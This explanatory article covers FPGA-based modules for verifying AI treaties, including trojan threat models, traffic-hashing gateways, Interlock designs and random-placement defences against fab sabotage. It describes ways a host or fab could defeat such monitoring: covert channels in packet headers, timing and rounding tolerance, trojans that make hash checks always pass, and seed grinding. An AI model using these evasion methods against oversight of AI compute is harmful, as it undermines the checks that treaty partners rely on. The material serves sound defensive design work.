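# FPGA-based verification modules for AI treaties: logic configured after fabrication

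## What is an FPGA, and whom must a treaty module be trusted against?

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that the user configures after it leaves the factory. It contains an array of small generic logic elements with a mesh of wires between them, and the user loads a file that sets what each element computes and which wires connect. The usual alternative for a specialised task is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), whose function is fixed during manufacture. Xilinx, an American company now owned by AMD, released the first commercially successful FPGA in the mid-1980s. Engineers use FPGAs in phone networks, missiles, cars and data centres, mostly where they need dedicated hardware but expect to revise the circuit, or will build too few units to justify the cost of a custom chip.

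Some proposals for verifying international agreements on AI also use FPGAs. If states agree to limit how they train or run AI systems, each will want evidence that the others comply. One way to get it is to install a verification module, a device at the data centre that measures AI computing or the traffic around it and reports on compliance. Neither side will want to rely on a module that the other could have rigged. FPGAs are appealing here because the factory that makes the chip (the fab) finishes its work before the checking circuit is on the chip. How much this protects against tampering depends on what the chip already contains when it leaves the fab and on who handles it afterwards.

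### Inside the chip

All commercial FPGAs build their logic from lookup tables (LUTs). A LUT is a small memory that holds the right output for every combination of its inputs. The inputs act as an address that selects one stored bit. A LUT with K inputs needs $2^K$ memory cells, so a two-input LUT needs four (Boutros and Betz, 2023, *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture*).

One job a verification module would do constantly is to check whether two bits match. The output should be 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ.

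| Input A | Input B | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The whole configuration of this LUT is the string 1001. If the same four cells held 0110, the same transistors would flag a mismatch, and if they held 0001, they would form an AND gate. Four bits have 16 possible patterns, one for each function of two binary inputs. The pattern 1111 outputs a match for all inputs, so an attacker who can change the two stored 0s to 1s can make this check always pass without altering the silicon.

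Real LUTs are larger. In the main Xilinx and Altera families, each LUT has six inputs and therefore 64 cells, and can also split into two five-input LUTs. A LUT keeps no record of earlier inputs, so designers pair it with a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit until the next tick of the clock. Flip-flops let a circuit count, wait and work through a sequence of steps.

Wires of fixed length run between the blocks of LUTs and meet at programmable switches. The configuration turns on the switches that carry a signal from one block to another. This wiring commonly takes up half or more of the area of the fabric, the repeating array of logic, memory and wiring. Kuon, Tessier and Rose (2008), in *FPGA Architecture*, note that most of the memory cells that hold a typical FPGA's configuration steer signals, and that most of the rest hold the contents of LUTs. Anyone reviewing a configuration is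 therefore mainly reviewing how signals are routed.

Modern FPGAs also contain hard blocks, which are fixed-function circuits such as memories, multipliers, clock generators, transceivers for fast network links and sometimes entire processors. Vendors include them because the same functions take more area and run more slowly when built from LUTs. A user can choose among a hard block's modes but cannot rebuild it, so this part of an FPGA is as fixed as an ASIC. A design cannot always avoid hard blocks. In Xilinx's Versal family, according to Boutros and Betz, external memory connects to the rest of the device only through a hard on-chip network.

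A designer writes gateware, a description of the circuit in a language such as Verilog, and a series of programs called the toolchain converts it into a form the chip can load. Synthesis turns the text into a list of logic elements and the connections between them, placement gives each element a location on the chip, and routing picks the wires that connect them. The result is the bitstream, a file of millions of configuration bits that set every programmable element.

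The configuration logic, another piece of fixed silicon, loads that file. At power-on, it reads the bitstream serially from a source such as flash memory, groups the bits and writes each group into the configuration cells in parallel. The user's circuit and any embedded processor can also access the configuration logic, so one part of the chip can change while another keeps running. The configuration logic can also read back what it has loaded and compute a checksum, a feature meant to catch bits that radiation has flipped.

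### Three ways to store a configuration

The cells that hold the configuration come in three main types. Static memory (SRAM) cells keep a bit only while they have power. Flash cells trap electric charge on an isolated gate, where it stays when the power goes off. An antifuse is an insulating spot between two conductors, and a high voltage breaks it down into a permanent link.

| Storage | At power-up | Later change |
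|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Blank until the configuration logic has loaded a bitstream, traditionally from a separate memory chip | Unlimited |
| Flash | Works at once | Possible, for a limited number of rewrites |
| Antifuse | Works at once | None |

SRAM dominates the market because it needs no manufacturing steps beyond the standard ones, so SRAM-based FPGAs can use the newest processes. Flash and antifuse FPGAs lag behind because they need extra steps that standard fabs do not run. When Kuon and colleagues wrote in 2008, the maker of one flash family rated it for 500 rewrites, and the most advanced antifuse parts used a process many generations old. Those figures are now out of date, but the reason for the lag remains. Some vendors also put flash on the chip to fill the SRAM cells at power-up, so the bitstream does not have to cross the circuit board.

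The storage type determines how often the two sides must worry about what is loaded onto a treaty module. An SRAM device must be reloaded after every power cut, and someone could substitute another file each time. A flash device keeps its circuit without power, so the concern is instead that someone could change it through the programming port. With an antifuse device, both sides could watch a single programming session and then permanently disable the port, but fixing a bug would require a new chip. All three types receive their circuit after fabrication, so the basic argument for FPGAs does not depend on the storage type.

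### From the vendor to the data centre

A working FPGA combines two products, a blank chip, or base array, and an application designed to run on it (Staub, Jha and Kapp, 2020, *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices*). Each has its own supply chain.

The vendor is the company that designs and sells the blank chip. *Securing a Silicon Pathway* (Kidd, Lee and Schneier, 2025) lists AMD and Altera as American vendors and Anlogic, Gowin and Pango as Chinese ones. A dishonest vendor, or a single dishonest employee, could plant a malicious circuit in the design. So could a supplier of design software, since the vendor's engineers depend on it at every step. The vendor then sends its layout to a fab, usually another company such as TSMC in Taiwan, which could alter or steal it. *Volatile FPGA design security* (Drimer, 2008) adds that some security schemes rely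 on keys or serial numbers inside the chip, and if the fab embeds these, the scheme is secure only if the fab is trustworthy.

After the wafer is manufactured and tested, an assembly firm cuts out the good dies and mounts them in packages. The firm could substitute a different die. The packaged chips go back to the vendor for a final test and then often pass through distributors, where relabelling is a known problem because package markings are trivial to change. Kidd and colleagues report that most manufacturing, packaging and testing for American vendors happens outside the United States.

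The second chain begins with the module's developer, who writes gateware, perhaps buys ready-made blocks from other firms, and runs the toolchain. The developer's code, the purchased blocks and the toolchain can each introduce an unwanted circuit. Synthesis programs come from several companies, but the later steps have traditionally needed the FPGA vendor's own software, which gives the vendor a second way to tamper with the design, besides the silicon. A board manufacturer then solders the FPGA next to its memory chip, power supply and connectors, and often writes the first bitstream into the memory. The manufacturer could swap a component, add one, or write a different file.

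From then on the module sits in the host's building. Anyone who controls the memory chip, the programming port or the update keys can change the circuit, and anyone who has the module on a lab bench can probe it. Drimer calls the person or group with the module the system owner, which could be, for example, a government that has recovered equipment from a fallen reconnaissance aircraft. A state that hosts a module is in a similar position because it has time, money and skilled staff, and it controls the room.

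These parties may work together. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, proposes a metric for how severe a threat becomes when adversaries at different stages collude. In commerce, collusion requires a conspiracy between companies. A government may achieve it by instructing firms under its own jurisdiction, so a treaty partner has to treat a vendor, a packager and a board maker in the same country as potentially one opponent.

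### Host and verifier

Commercial FPGA security developed to stop customers and rivals from copying a developer's design. A treaty instead involves two parties who each see the other as the attacker. The host is the state or company whose AI computing is inspected, and the verifier is the party that inspects it.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that computes hashes, short fingerprints of data, for all traffic in and out of an AI data centre. They require that the host be unable to hide significant amounts of information in that traffic, because it could then smuggle out the results of undeclared work. They also require that the verifier receive only the hashes.

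The host fears spying and sabotage. A module close to AI hardware may handle model weights, customer data or the keys that protect them, and even a slow leak can matter. A one-terabyte model would leak in under three days at 40 megabits per second, a rate that Cankaya and colleagues calculate for a different covert channel. An encryption key, at a few hundred bits, could leak through almost any channel. The verifier mainly fears that the module will report compliance while the host breaks the agreement.

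Each side's distrust of the other's chip industry heightens both fears. Kidd and colleagues expect growing Chinese FPGA capacity to bring higher security risks for American buyers. As an example of the kind of risk they mean, they cite undocumented communication devices that analysts found in Chinese-made power inverters. A Chinese host has just as clear a reason to be wary of an American FPGA, because its designer is subject to American law. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 study of compliance-checking processors for AI chips, considers blocs that trust their own members' components but not those of the other bloc.

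Drimer advises against relying on the textbook remedy, a third party that everyone trusts, even in ordinary commerce, because it makes a tempting target and may not exist. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey of chip verification methods by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They try to design their own gateway without any jointly trusted processor, although they expect to build it partly from FPGAs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) instead keeps a central checking processor and requires that outsiders be able to audit it even if they trust neither its designers nor its manufacturers.

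"Trusted" covers three different demands on a module, and a design can meet one while failing another.

Integrity means that the module's reports are true. A false report of compliance would mislead the verifier, and a false report of a violation could seriously harm the host. Confidentiality means that the module sends out only what the parties agreed to. Availability means that the module keeps working. If the data centre's traffic runs through the module, someone could use a remote off-switch in it to disrupt the host's operations. If the module only monitors the traffic, its failure leaves the verifier without information, so a host with something to hide might want it to fail in a way that looks accidental.

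Staub and colleagues describe a defence that protects integrity but not confidentiality. Three versions of a circuit from different suppliers run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If one version gives a wrong answer, the other two outvote it, but the vote does not stop a version from leaking secrets through a side channel, because it only compares outputs.

### Hardware trojans and the claim about the fab

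FPGAs are meant to reduce the threat of hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuitry. A trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the harm that follows. The trigger may be external, such as a particular input, or internal, such as a count of elapsed time or a temperature. Staub and colleagues list four payloads (changed function, degraded performance, leaked information and denial of service), and each of these compromises at least one of the three properties. *VeriChat* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for finding such flaws, presents a typical demonstration in which an encryption circuit behaves correctly until it receives a rare input sequence, then leaks its secret key. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include that sequence.

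That trojan sits in a purchased design block, where a reviewer with the source might find it. A trojan in the blank FPGA would be in the silicon, and Staub and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 100 logic gates could be enough to make one.

A fab that wants to corrupt an ASIC has the finished checking circuit and can target the exact wires that carry the verdict, whereas with an FPGA it has only the generic array. *Building Your Own Trusted Execution Environments Using FPGA* (2022) reaches a related conclusion about secure computing. Users who build a processor out of FPGA logic need to trust only the modules that configure the FPGA and the tools that verify the design, instead of blindly trusting a whole proprietary processor. For treaties, the claim is that host and verifier need to trust the fab less with an FPGA than with an ASIC, because the fab cannot easily sabotage a checking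 circuit that does not exist when it makes the chip.

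## Which verification jobs would an FPGA do in an AI data centre?

FPGAs can easily fingerprint a stream of network packets, but they are much less suited to repeating an AI chip's arithmetic. Proposals differ on whether to put the module on the data centre's links to the outside world, on the links between servers, or beside each accelerator, the chip (usually a GPU) that does the AI computing. The closer the module is to the accelerator, the more it can reveal about the computation and the more data it has to handle.

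### Fingerprinting traffic at the gateway

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose covers every link between the cluster and the outside world. They place it just inside the point where the operator removes internet encryption, so it handles readable data. The gateway is meant to make it infeasible for the host to send out the results of undeclared work without leaving a record, though it cannot stop the host from running that work.

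A sender can hide a message in packet header fields that it chooses freely, such as the port number. If port 5000 means 0 and port 5001 means 1, a thousand connections per second carry about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway therefore overwrites these fields before any hashing starts. It uses random values because outsiders could hijack connections if the values were predictable. But whoever picks the random values could also hide a message in them, so the host and the verifier each supply a number generator. Each device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit, so neither side controls the result. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets do not have to wait.

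The stage that does the overwriting is called an active warden. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right recipient. For TCP, the most common internet protocol, the table takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection. The warden also holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message.

A hash processor computes one hash over the contents of a group of packets and sends it to the verifier on a dedicated fibre. The host stores the full data. The hash commits the host to that data, because finding different data with the same hash is infeasible.

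The verifier checks hashes later. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and a model answers two prompts with 120 and 70 tokens (short pieces of text), sending one token per packet. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the host must send both prompts and answers to a secure facility, which re-runs the model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. A match with the original hash shows that the declared work accounts for this traffic.

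The verifier needs to challenge only a sample of the records. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, a verifier that makes $k$ random challenges finds at least one false record with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With 3,200 challenges, it has a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is.

The size of each group also affects the host's privacy. If a hash covered a single token in an otherwise predictable packet, the verifier could try each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary until the hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing longer runs of packets.

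### How the gateway avoids a shared processor

The host and the verifier never have to trust the same processor. The verifier relies on the hash processor, but the host worries that it might send out more than hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without electronics, gives the host a copy of everything on the verifier's link. The host has the original data, so it can recompute each hash and compare. The timing of the hashes could also carry a message, so the host controls a re-timing stage on the link, and a second splitter lets the verifier check that this stage has not altered the data.

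Each side still needs hardware it trusts to do the checking. A splitter also can only detect a leak, not prevent it, so the verifier may already have an extra message by the time the host notices it on the fibre.

### The FPGA's share of the work

Cankaya and colleagues assign FPGAs to tapping and hashing. Their worst case is a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, with every token sent in its own 200-byte message. That comes to 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second. On a Xilinx Virtex-7 FPGA, one circuit for the SHA-3 hash function handles about 34 gigabits per second and takes about 5,500 LUTs. Twelve copies would handle about 410 gigabits per second and take 66,000 LUTs, or 13% of those on a commercial FPGA that costs about $4,000.

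These figures cover only hashing. Cankaya and colleagues expect to spread the header rewriting, which must track every connection, over many software packet processors. A real gateway might therefore combine FPGAs with ordinary processors, and only the FPGAs would have the protection that comes from loading the circuit after fabrication.

Storage looks affordable. In the same worst case, the host would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of data for a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, which is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

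The biggest gap is in the AI outputs. When the secure facility re-runs a model, rounding differences can change the result slightly, so the check has to tolerate small deviations. A dishonest host could hide about 0.1 bits of data per token in that tolerance. For 200,000 accelerators at full load, this adds up to about 40 megabits per second, enough to steal a large model within days. The solution is to make the model's computation repeat bit for bit; a faster FPGA would not help. Cankaya and colleagues consider exact repetition increasingly practical if the host logs details such as the software version and how it batched the requests.

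By comparison, faked hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day. The design does not limit hidden incoming messages, and it relies on physical monitoring to close every other outgoing channel, including radio signals and power lines.

### The Guarantee Processor and the Interlock

A gateway at the edge gives the verifier no direct view of what the accelerators compute. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) puts the checks next to the accelerator instead. Its Guarantee Processor collects measurements, checks them against agreed rules and issues a signed certificate, so the sensitive data can stay on the device. It could draw on the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. A secure enclosure around both chips would reveal tampering or disable the accelerator in response. Petrie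 and Aarne list FPGAs as one option for running the rule-checking logic, partly because outsiders can audit the configuration.

A separate device that only requests data from the accelerator may receive false data. The Interlock, a component on the accelerator's data path, is meant to solve this. In the full design, all data and instructions must pass through it, so the Guarantee Processor can monitor or block them without anyone having to trust the accelerator's internals. The Interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it, which lets the Guarantee Processor control which accelerators work together.

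Interlocks could, for example, enforce a cap on the number of operations that go into a model. Each Interlock keeps a list with a separate operation count for every accelerator whose work has influenced its data, and attaches the list to whatever it sends. The receiving Interlock adds any new entries to its own list and, where both lists include the same accelerator, keeps the higher count.

Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and returns it. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. A list of separate counts gives 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. The list takes up about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators. A host could try to reset the count by feeding in earlier results as outside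 data, so the Interlock would hash incoming data and require either an auditor's approval or a delay, perhaps of months.

Checking other rules requires knowing more about the computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare each operation as it happens, and that the Guarantee Processor recompute a random portion to see whether the results match. They would like it to keep up with one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. At 10 kilobytes per second per accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would generate a gigabyte of declarations every second, so many devices would have to share the analysis.

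The Interlock's location determines how fast it must be. For Nvidia's H100 accelerator, Petrie and Aarne give the following data rates and roughly estimate how much effort it would take to encrypt each path.

| Data path | Data rate | Encryption effort, as a share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| To the accelerator's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| To nearby accelerators (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3% |
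| Towards the wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

They favour the slowest of these paths and would build the Interlock into the network card, which other firms can replace without redesigning the accelerator. But a network card handles only the traffic that leaves the server. The card could also read the accelerator's memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated host may be able to falsify those readings.

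### Taps between the servers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, one of which uses network taps to record the data that accelerators exchange. Tapping an individual chip would mean modifying proprietary links that carry terabytes per second, or the memory connections inside the chip's package. The links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second and use more open standards, but tapping them captures less of the computation.

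At these rates, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Even at the slowest rate, it would fill more than 8,000 drives a day. One tap on one server could handle more than twice the outgoing traffic that Cankaya and colleagues estimate for their entire cluster. The tap therefore has to keep a random sample, process the data as it arrives, or both.

In the sampling version that Baker and colleagues sketch, taps log random samples of the traffic, including kernels, the small programs that accelerators run. The verifier re-runs some kernels on chips that both sides have secured, to check that the kernels do what the host claims. It then has to establish from the samples that the cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Encryption between accelerators would make verification harder, because the host would have to disclose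 keys to the secured chips or switch the encryption off.

Sampling also fails if the host can predict which packets the tap will keep, since it could send the incriminating ones at other times. Hashing every packet avoids this, because the hashes commit the host to what it sent before the verifier chooses what to inspect. But the host must then store the original data or be able to regenerate it exactly, and there is far more data inside the cluster than at the gateway.

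### Matching the jobs to the chip

FPGAs work best when the same short sequence of operations applies to every item in a stream, because the designer can lay out the steps in order in hardware and run many copies in parallel. They are less suited to jobs that need a lot of arithmetic or long, branching programs. A fixed chip would be faster and more efficient at all of these jobs, including those that suit an FPGA best.

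| Job | What the module handles | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Every packet on a link | Very good | Fixed steps, easy to run in parallel |
| Sampling | Every packet, of which it keeps a few | Very good | Needs little logic beyond a fair source of randomness |
| Encryption | Every packet on a link | Good at network speeds | Blocks can be encrypted separately, but memory links are much faster |
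| Signing | A short report from time to time | Adequate | Speed matters little, safe storage of the key matters a lot |
| Rule checking | Headers, counts or whole programs | Mixed | Simple rules suit logic, complex ones suit software |
| Recomputation | Large blocks of numbers | Poor | Needs the arithmetic power of an accelerator |

Rule checking varies most in difficulty. The operation count needs little more than counters and comparisons. An FPGA can also recognise patterns in packets very quickly. *High Throughput Low Latency Network Intrusion Detection on FPGAs* (Farooq, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) reports a LUT-based classifier that makes more than 1.1 billion decisions per second with over 99.9% accuracy. But that classifier detects network intrusions from one packet at a time. Signs that a cluster is training a forbidden model may only appear across many packets from many machines,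 and the host would be trying to disguise them.

Signing takes little computing power, but the secret key has to survive a power cut. An SRAM-based FPGA must store the key outside the programmable logic, for example in a hard block, so signing depends partly on circuitry fixed during fabrication.

Recomputation has a similar problem on a larger scale. Petrie and Aarne use a figure of about 2,000 trillion simple operations per second for an H100, and even 1/192 of that is about 10 trillion. An FPGA would do most of this work in its hard multipliers, which the fab could target in advance. The FPGA would also have to reproduce the accelerator's rounding.

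It makes sense to move recomputation off the module. Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* separates the heavy hardware that re-runs workloads from small, security-critical circuits that hash, compare and control what information passes. In Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, the heavy hardware is an isolated copy of the host's system. A tap sends it only the inputs and compares its outputs with those the host claimed. An FPGA can easily compare two 256-bit hashes, which takes 256 copies of the two-bit match circuit from the LUT example and some logic to combine their results.

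### What engineers have built

The closest working devices come from other fields. Cankaya and colleagues point to FPGA-based taps from Arista, dozens of which the German stock exchange uses to timestamp trades, and to active wardens that other researchers ran at 100 gigabits per second on network switches. FETA's *Results and deployment* describes an FPGA traffic probe that ran on two 100-gigabit links in the live network of CESNET, the Czech research network operator, and a 400-gigabit version that passed laboratory tests. CESNET also publishes a framework for building such FPGA applications. The speeds are therefore achievable, but an exchange or network operator chooses and controls its own equipment, so these examples do not show that two hostile states could both rely on such a device.

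The treaty versions exist mostly as designs. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their gateway in software, at about 39 megabits per second, which is some 8,000 times too slow for their worst case. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* outlines a hashing device behind a tap but leaves open what it should hash, with options ranging from whole packets to their contents alone. Baker and colleagues say that engineers have yet to design or identify suitable taps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules", and the one prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power. Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that a full system would require a project costing $10 million to $100 million, and could be deployed in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate with existing data centres.

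Analogue sensing has got further. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200 accelerator, taken with current sensors from Amodo. For network taps, Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calls for pilots, starting with a retrofit of a system that only runs finished models. Cankaya and colleagues think that a first demonstration would need only one server running such models, an FPGA-based gateway and a verification server, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time.

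## Why is it harder for a fab to sabotage a circuit that is loaded later?

A fab that wants to secretly sabotage a verification module needs a small change with a precise effect. A trojan that makes a hash comparison always succeed must connect to the wire that carries the result, and one that leaks a signing key must connect to the cells that hold the key. An ASIC's layout shows the fab where that wire and those cells are.

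On an FPGA, the toolchain picks those wires and cells when it places and routes the design, which may be years after the fab made the chip. A fab that alters the chip therefore has to guess where the critical logic will be and what the change will do to it. For example, the two-bit match check is a LUT that stores 1001, and on a chip with 100,000 LUTs it could end up in any of them. Suppose the fab has altered one LUT so that its two middle cells read 1 when a certain signal arrives. If the match check is in that LUT, the signal makes it report a match for every input. If part of a packet counter is there, the counter goes wrong and someone may investigate. If the design leaves that LUT empty, nothing happens.

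A fab can avoid guessing where a circuit will be placed by attacking something every design uses, such as the configuration logic. Loading the circuit after fabrication does not protect against trojans of that kind. The fab can also build a trojan general enough to work wherever the circuit is placed. *Threat modeling for FPGA software backdoors* (2014), a post on the blog Silicon Exposed, considers this second option for an FPGA without hard blocks. The fab does not know which LUTs and flip-flops will hold sensitive data, what format the data will have, or which pins will connect to a network. A general back door would have to watch every pin for a secret code and then be able to read or change anything on the chip. It would have to recognise the code on a slow serial line as well as on a fast network link that splits its data across several pins. The blogger doubts that such a trojan could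 be simple enough to go unnoticed in even a casual look at the pin circuitry and fast enough not to slow the chip down. This is a conjecture, and the blogger knew of no published work that had tested it.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument goes back to at least 2007, when Trimberger's *Trusted Design in FPGAs* applied it to sensitive government systems. Trimberger worked for Xilinx, which had an interest in selling to such customers. He compares the blank FPGA to a computer and the bitstream to a program. Someone may tamper with the computer at the factory, but the program has not been loaded yet. An attacker at the fab "doesn't know where to insert malicious logic", so it can at most raise the odds that its change will affect the eventual design.

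Trimberger also suggests ways to lower those odds. One is to place three copies of the critical logic in different parts of the chip and take a majority vote. Commercial sales also help, because a fab that cannot tell which chips will go to sensitive customers has to tamper with all of them. Thousands of ordinary customers might then run into the fault and return their chips for inspection. He concedes that the features that protect the bitstream are a better target than the fabric, but thinks they are small enough to verify completely.

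Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust under Hardware Trojan Attacks*, accept that the fab does not know the design but still consider fab trojans a practical threat. The fab can scatter many trojans across the chip, each triggered by particular logic values nearby, to raise the chance that one of them affects the design. They consider even a low chance unacceptable in a mission-critical system. They also object that triplication takes so much area and power that designers could use it for only a few functions, and that it fails if a trojan corrupts the output of the voting circuit.

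Hardware designer Andrew Huang turned to FPGAs because he no longer trusted the alternatives. In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, a 2019 post on his blog, Bunnie Studios, he argues that open hardware is no more trustworthy than closed hardware. Users can check a program against its published hash just before they run it, but they have no similar check for a chip. To compare a modern chip with its published design, a laboratory has to strip it layer by layer, which destroys it, or use a microscope the size of a building. Huang had edited chip masks himself after a design was supposedly final, so he knew how easily a factory could do the same.

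Huang was planning Betrusted, a pocket device for private messages, login codes and digital currency, and he decided to build its processor inside an FPGA. Its development kit, Precursor, uses a Xilinx Spartan-7 and a smaller FPGA from Lattice, according to Hackaday's *Bunnie's Betrusted Makes First Appearance as Mobile FPGA-Based SoC Development Kit* (2020). In *Precursor*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Huang (2020) described the FPGA as delaying the "binding" of the processor to the hardware. Users choose the processor's design after they receive the chip, so they can add their own countermeasures. According to Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, if researchers later discover a way to exploit the FPGA's fabric, users can change the processor design to counter it. With a fixed chip, they would have to replace the chip.

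Huang's main addition to Trimberger's argument is random placement. A user can change a random number, or seed, in the source code to make the toolchain produce a different layout. In the 2019 Bunnie Studios post, he compares this to address space layout randomisation, which operating systems use to load programs at unpredictable places in memory. He says the method is "not bulletproof" but takes little effort. He argues that a fab would have to alter the fabric so widely to defeat every layout that the die would grow visibly, and an X-ray could reveal this without damaging the chip.

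A rough calculation supports him for trojans of ordinary size. If each trojan takes 100 gates, close to the estimate Staub and colleagues cite, adding one to each of 100,000 LUTs takes 10 million gates. But a change of a few transistors per LUT would be much harder to see, and so would 100-gate trojans at only a few hundred sites.

Huang has since moved to a fixed chip, the Baochip-1x, whose processor core descends directly from the one in Precursor, according to Bunnie Studios' *Baochip-1x*. He switched because Precursor costs about $600, while an evaluation board for the new chip costs about $9. Crowd Supply's *Xous 0.10.0 Introducing Baochip-1x Support* acknowledges that the change gives up the supply-chain protection of compiling one's own FPGA code. To compensate, the new chip has a polished back that lets owners inspect the silicon with infrared light. Price matters less for a treaty,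 since a few hundred dollars per module is a tiny part of the cost of an AI data centre.

Petrie and Aarne apply the argument to AI verification in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They give three reasons to use FPGAs: the configuration can be audited, the uniform structure might make physical irregularities easier to spot, and the parties can load different but equivalent versions of the same logic, which would make many trojans impractical. Only the last reason depends on configuring the chip after fabrication.

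For that reason they cite a 2014 paper by four of the six researchers who wrote the 2016 study that warned about fab trojans. These researchers think FPGAs need equivalent versions as a defence, which is different from saying that FPGAs are safe because the fab does not know the design. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues also say that the uniform structure makes an FPGA easier to reverse engineer than an ASIC, and that special modules such as the clock manager stand out from the repeating pattern as targets.

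### How much random placement helps

An example with made-up numbers shows what random placement can achieve. An FPGA has 100,000 LUTs, and the treaty circuit has 50 critical ones. The fab has sabotaged 10 LUTs, in the same positions on every chip because all the chips come from the same masks. If the critical logic lands at random, the chance that at least one critical LUT falls on a sabotaged site is

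$$1-\left(1-\frac{50}{100{,}000}\right)^{10}\approx 0.5\%$$

Now suppose that the parties install 10,000 modules. They can use one placement for all of them or generate a separate one for each.

| Placement | Chance that sabotage affects at least one module | Number of modules affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all modules | About 0.5% | All 10,000 or none |
| Different for each module | Almost 100% | About 50 |

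The expected number of compromised modules is 50 whether the whole fleet shares one placement or each module has its own. Separate placements prevent a single lucky guess from compromising the whole fleet, but the fab will almost certainly compromise at least one module.

The host and the verifier may therefore prefer different placements. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker might need only one compromised device to steal sensitive data, but thousands or millions to get around limits on how a state uses its chips. A verifier would prefer separate placements, because if 50 modules in 10,000 give false reports, the host can hide only about 0.5% of its computing. For the verifier, that is much better than a small risk that every report is false. A host that fears the theft of its model has reason to prefer a shared placement, which gives it a 99.5% chance that no module leaks. The host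 can accept separate placements more easily if it can inspect everything the module sends, as in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

The fab can raise its chance of success by sabotaging more sites, as Mal-Sarkar and colleagues warn, though each extra site is also one more that an inspector could find. With 100 sabotaged LUTs, the chance that a given placement of the circuit uses at least one of them rises to about 5%. With 1,000, or 1% of the fabric, it rises to about 40%.

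Triplicating the critical logic makes sabotage less likely to succeed. With 10 sabotaged sites, the chance that sabotage affects two or more of the three copies is about 1 in 15,000. But a majority vote on one bit needs its own LUT, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling on a sabotaged site. The voter is more likely to fail than the triplicated logic, so designers would have to protect it separately.

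These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because most hits would not help the fab. A sabotaged LUT that visibly breaks the circuit reveals the sabotage, and one that changes an unimportant case has no useful effect.

In another respect the figures are too reassuring, because placement software clusters logic rather than scattering it evenly. It keeps connected elements close together, and close to the pins and hard blocks they use, so that signals arrive on time. A fab could therefore concentrate its sabotage around the network transceivers, where a traffic-hashing circuit would probably sit. Designers could spread the critical logic out more, but the longer wires would slow it down.

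The calculation also assumes that nobody who knows the sabotaged sites can influence the placement. If one state controls the fab and chooses the seed, it can keep trying seeds until one puts a critical LUT where it wants. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, it would need about 200 attempts on average, which is easy on a cluster of ordinary computers. Neither side should therefore choose the seed alone. They could generate it jointly, as with the gateway's random numbers. They would also need a toolchain that gives the same result for the same seed, so that each could repeat the run. A toolchain that has been tampered with could ignore the seed and place critical logic on the sabotaged sites.

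### Secrecy and timing

Trimberger assumes that the customer loads the bitstream at a secure facility and that the fab never learns what it contains. A treaty cannot rely on this secrecy, because the host and verifier both have to examine the gateware and will probably want outside experts to do so too. Once reviewers in two rival states have studied a design, a fab in either state may obtain it.

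FPGAs stay in production for many years, so a fab may still be making the same model after the treaty design is public. If all modules share one published bitstream, the fab can look up the position of every critical LUT and change its masks to match. It then knows nearly as much as a fab that makes an ASIC. It could also learn from the published board design which pins carry network traffic, which the fab in the Silicon Exposed post does not know.

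A fab cannot target a circuit that did not exist when it finished the chip, but it may be able to target one that already existed and was only loaded later. A treaty is therefore protected only if the circuit is designed after the chip is finished, and both sides need convincing evidence of that order.

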